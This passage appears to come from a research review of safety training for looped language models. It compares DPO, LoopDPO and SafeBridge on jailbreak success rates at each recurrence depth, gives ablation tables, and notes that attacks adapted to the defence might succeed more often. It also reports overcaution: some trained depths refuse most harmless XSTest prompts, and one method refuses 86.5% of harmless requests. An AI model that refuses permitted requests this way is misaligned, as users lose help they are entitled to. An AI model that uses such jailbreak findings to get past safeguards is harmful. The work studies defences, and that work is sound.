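| 2.6B, LoopDPO | 33.27% | 42.69% | 62.19% | 42.62% | 45.19% |
| 2.6B, SafeBridge | 14.13% | 7.66% | 9.35% | 8.26% | 9.85% |

LoopDPO did no better than DPO on either model, though it changed which depths benefited. On the 2.6B model, DPO lowered attack success by 6.11 points at depth 4 but raised it by 4.50 at depth 2. LoopDPO did not raise it at depth 2, but lowered it by only 1.07 points at depth 4, where its loss had a quarter of the weight. Yang and colleagues' random draw similarly reduces the weight of the loss on a DEQ's last state.

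Neither version achieved much, so the training signal may have been weak. In 44% of the pairs both responses are unsafe, so DPO teaches the model to prefer one unsafe response to another. Those pairs can't be the whole explanation, because SafeDPO, a variant trained at depth 4 without them, did only slightly better than DPO, with average attack success of 20.85% on the 1.4B model and 44.30% on the 2.6B.

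Azizi and colleagues had more success with safety training at randomly chosen depths, the closest language-model counterpart to Yang and colleagues' random draw. Standard safety training made the shallow model safe only by making it also refuse 86.5% of harmless requests. At one pass, it refused harmful requests at a rate just 11.8 points higher than harmless ones. Training at random depths widened this gap to 39.9 points.

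On the looped model Huginn, training at random depths kept the rate of harmful help at or below 4.0% at every depth from 1 to 32, while standard training let it reach 19.4%. Random-depth training did not reduce accuracy at full depth. These tests used plain requests, so they don't show whether this training would have protected against the jailbreaks that defeated LoopDPO.

### What SafeBridge adds

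SafeBridge changes the network as well as the loss. After every layer at depths 2, 3 and 4, it rescales and shifts each channel u of the state:

u · (1 + tanh a) + b

Each depth has its own learned a and b for every layer, so training can adjust one depth with less effect on the others. Both start at zero, so the layer's output is initially unchanged. SafeBridge also feeds a copy of the state at depth 2, scaled by a learned gate, into depths 3 and 4 in the 1.4B model and into depth 3 only in the 2.6B model. These additions increase the number of weights by about 0.02%, but the model no longer applies exactly the same block at every pass, and it has no a and b for a fifth pass.

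In the loss, labels mark each response as safe or unsafe. With s = +1 for a safe response and −1 for an unsafe one, the safety score at depth d is q = s · β · r_d, and the penalty is

log( 1 + e^(1 − q) )

If both responses in a pair are unsafe, this penalty lowers the probability of both. It has 85% of the weight at each depth, and the DPO loss has the rest.

Another part of the loss puts extra weight on the worst depth. It combines the losses w_d at depths 2 to 4 with a smooth version of the maximum:

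0.1 · log( average over d of e^(w_d/0.1) )

For losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, this term is 0.89, and almost 99% of its gradient comes from the worst depth. SafeBridge weights this term and the ordinary mean equally, so the worst depth receives about two thirds of the total gradient in this example. The result is a softened form of the worst-state loss discussed earlier for DEQs.

The last part penalises any fall in a response's safety score from one depth to the next. LyaNet similarly required a classifier's loss to keep falling during the run.

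Wang and colleagues removed these parts one at a time from the 1.4B model and tested it on one of the four sets of harmful requests. A reversal in the table means the same attack got a safe answer at one depth and a harmful one at the next.

| Version | Mean attack success | Worst depth | Worst of 48 combinations | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SafeBridge | 4.40% | 11.92% | 24% | 1.83% |
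| No depth-specific scaling | 15.35% | 25.25% | 59% | 3.17% |
| No link from depth 2 | 7.69% | 15.83% | 31% | 7.17% |
| No safety-label penalty | 20.83% | 29.67% | 47% | 4.08% |
| No extra weight on the worst depth | 6.75% | 18.42% | 29% | 2.46% |
| No ordinary mean | 9.13% | 15.33% | 27% | 6.17% |
| No penalty for falling safety | 5.19% | 13.83% | 33% | 3.29% |

The safety labels made the largest difference to mean attack success, followed by the depth-specific scaling. The scaling's effect suggests that updates for different depths conflict when the depths share every weight. Removing the link or the ordinary mean caused the most reversals, more than removing the penalty designed to prevent them. Without the extra weight on the worst depth, the result at the worst depth was 6.5 points worse. The penalty for falling safety had the smallest effect on the mean, which could be due to chance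 because the runs were not repeated.

None of these versions applied the safety penalty at depth 4 alone, so the ablations do not show how much SafeBridge gains from supervising several depths. The only indirect evidence here is from depth 1, which has no loss of its own. On the 1.4B model, SafeBridge lowered attack success from 20.52% to 12.07% at depth 1 and from 28.80% to 1.05% at depth 3. Part of the benefit apparently reached depth 1 through the shared weights, though depth 1 also lacks the separate scaling.

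The headline rates of 4.56% and 9.85% probably understate the risk. Wang and colleagues made one set of attacks for each model size and reused it on every trained version, so the attacks were not adapted to SafeBridge. As with the test-time defences described earlier, an attack designed for the defended model could succeed much more often. Even with the reused attacks, someone who tried those made for all four depths would succeed 8–15% of the time on the 1.4B model, depending on the attack method, and 24–26% of the time on the 2.6B.

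### General ability and needless refusals

SafeBridge did not reduce general ability at depth 4, the only depth where Wang and colleagues measured it. The 1.4B model scored 80.82% on GSM8K, compared with 80.52% after DPO and 78.17% originally. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it scored 79.88%, compared with 78.05% after DPO and 68.90% originally. Most of the HumanEval improvement came from the initial training on examples, which alone raised the score to 78.05%. The 2.6B model solved three fewer HumanEval problems with SafeBridge than with DPO.

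A model can also become safer by refusing too much. The table shows how often the 1.4B model refused the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which tests for needless refusals.

| Training | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.4% | 7.6% | 9.2% | 10.0% |
| Examples only | 1.2% | 62.8% | 22.0% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 3.6% | 63.2% | 21.2% | 1.6% |
| SafeBridge | 5.6% | 51.6% | 20.8% | 6.0% |

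After training on examples, depth 2 had an attack success rate of only 3.27%, but it also refused most of these harmless prompts. Azizi and colleagues saw the same pattern after standard safety training. SafeBridge copies the state from this depth into later ones, which could carry over some of its tendency to refuse.

The result at depth 4, where the 1.4B model gives its final answer, is more convincing. Attacks succeeded 4.16% of the time with SafeBridge, compared with 35.44% with DPO. SafeBridge also caused more needless refusals than DPO. On XSTest it refused 6.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for DPO and 10.0% for the original model. On OR-Bench-Hard, a larger and harder test of needless refusals, it refused 14.10%, more than both DPO (4.40%) and the original model (10.08%).
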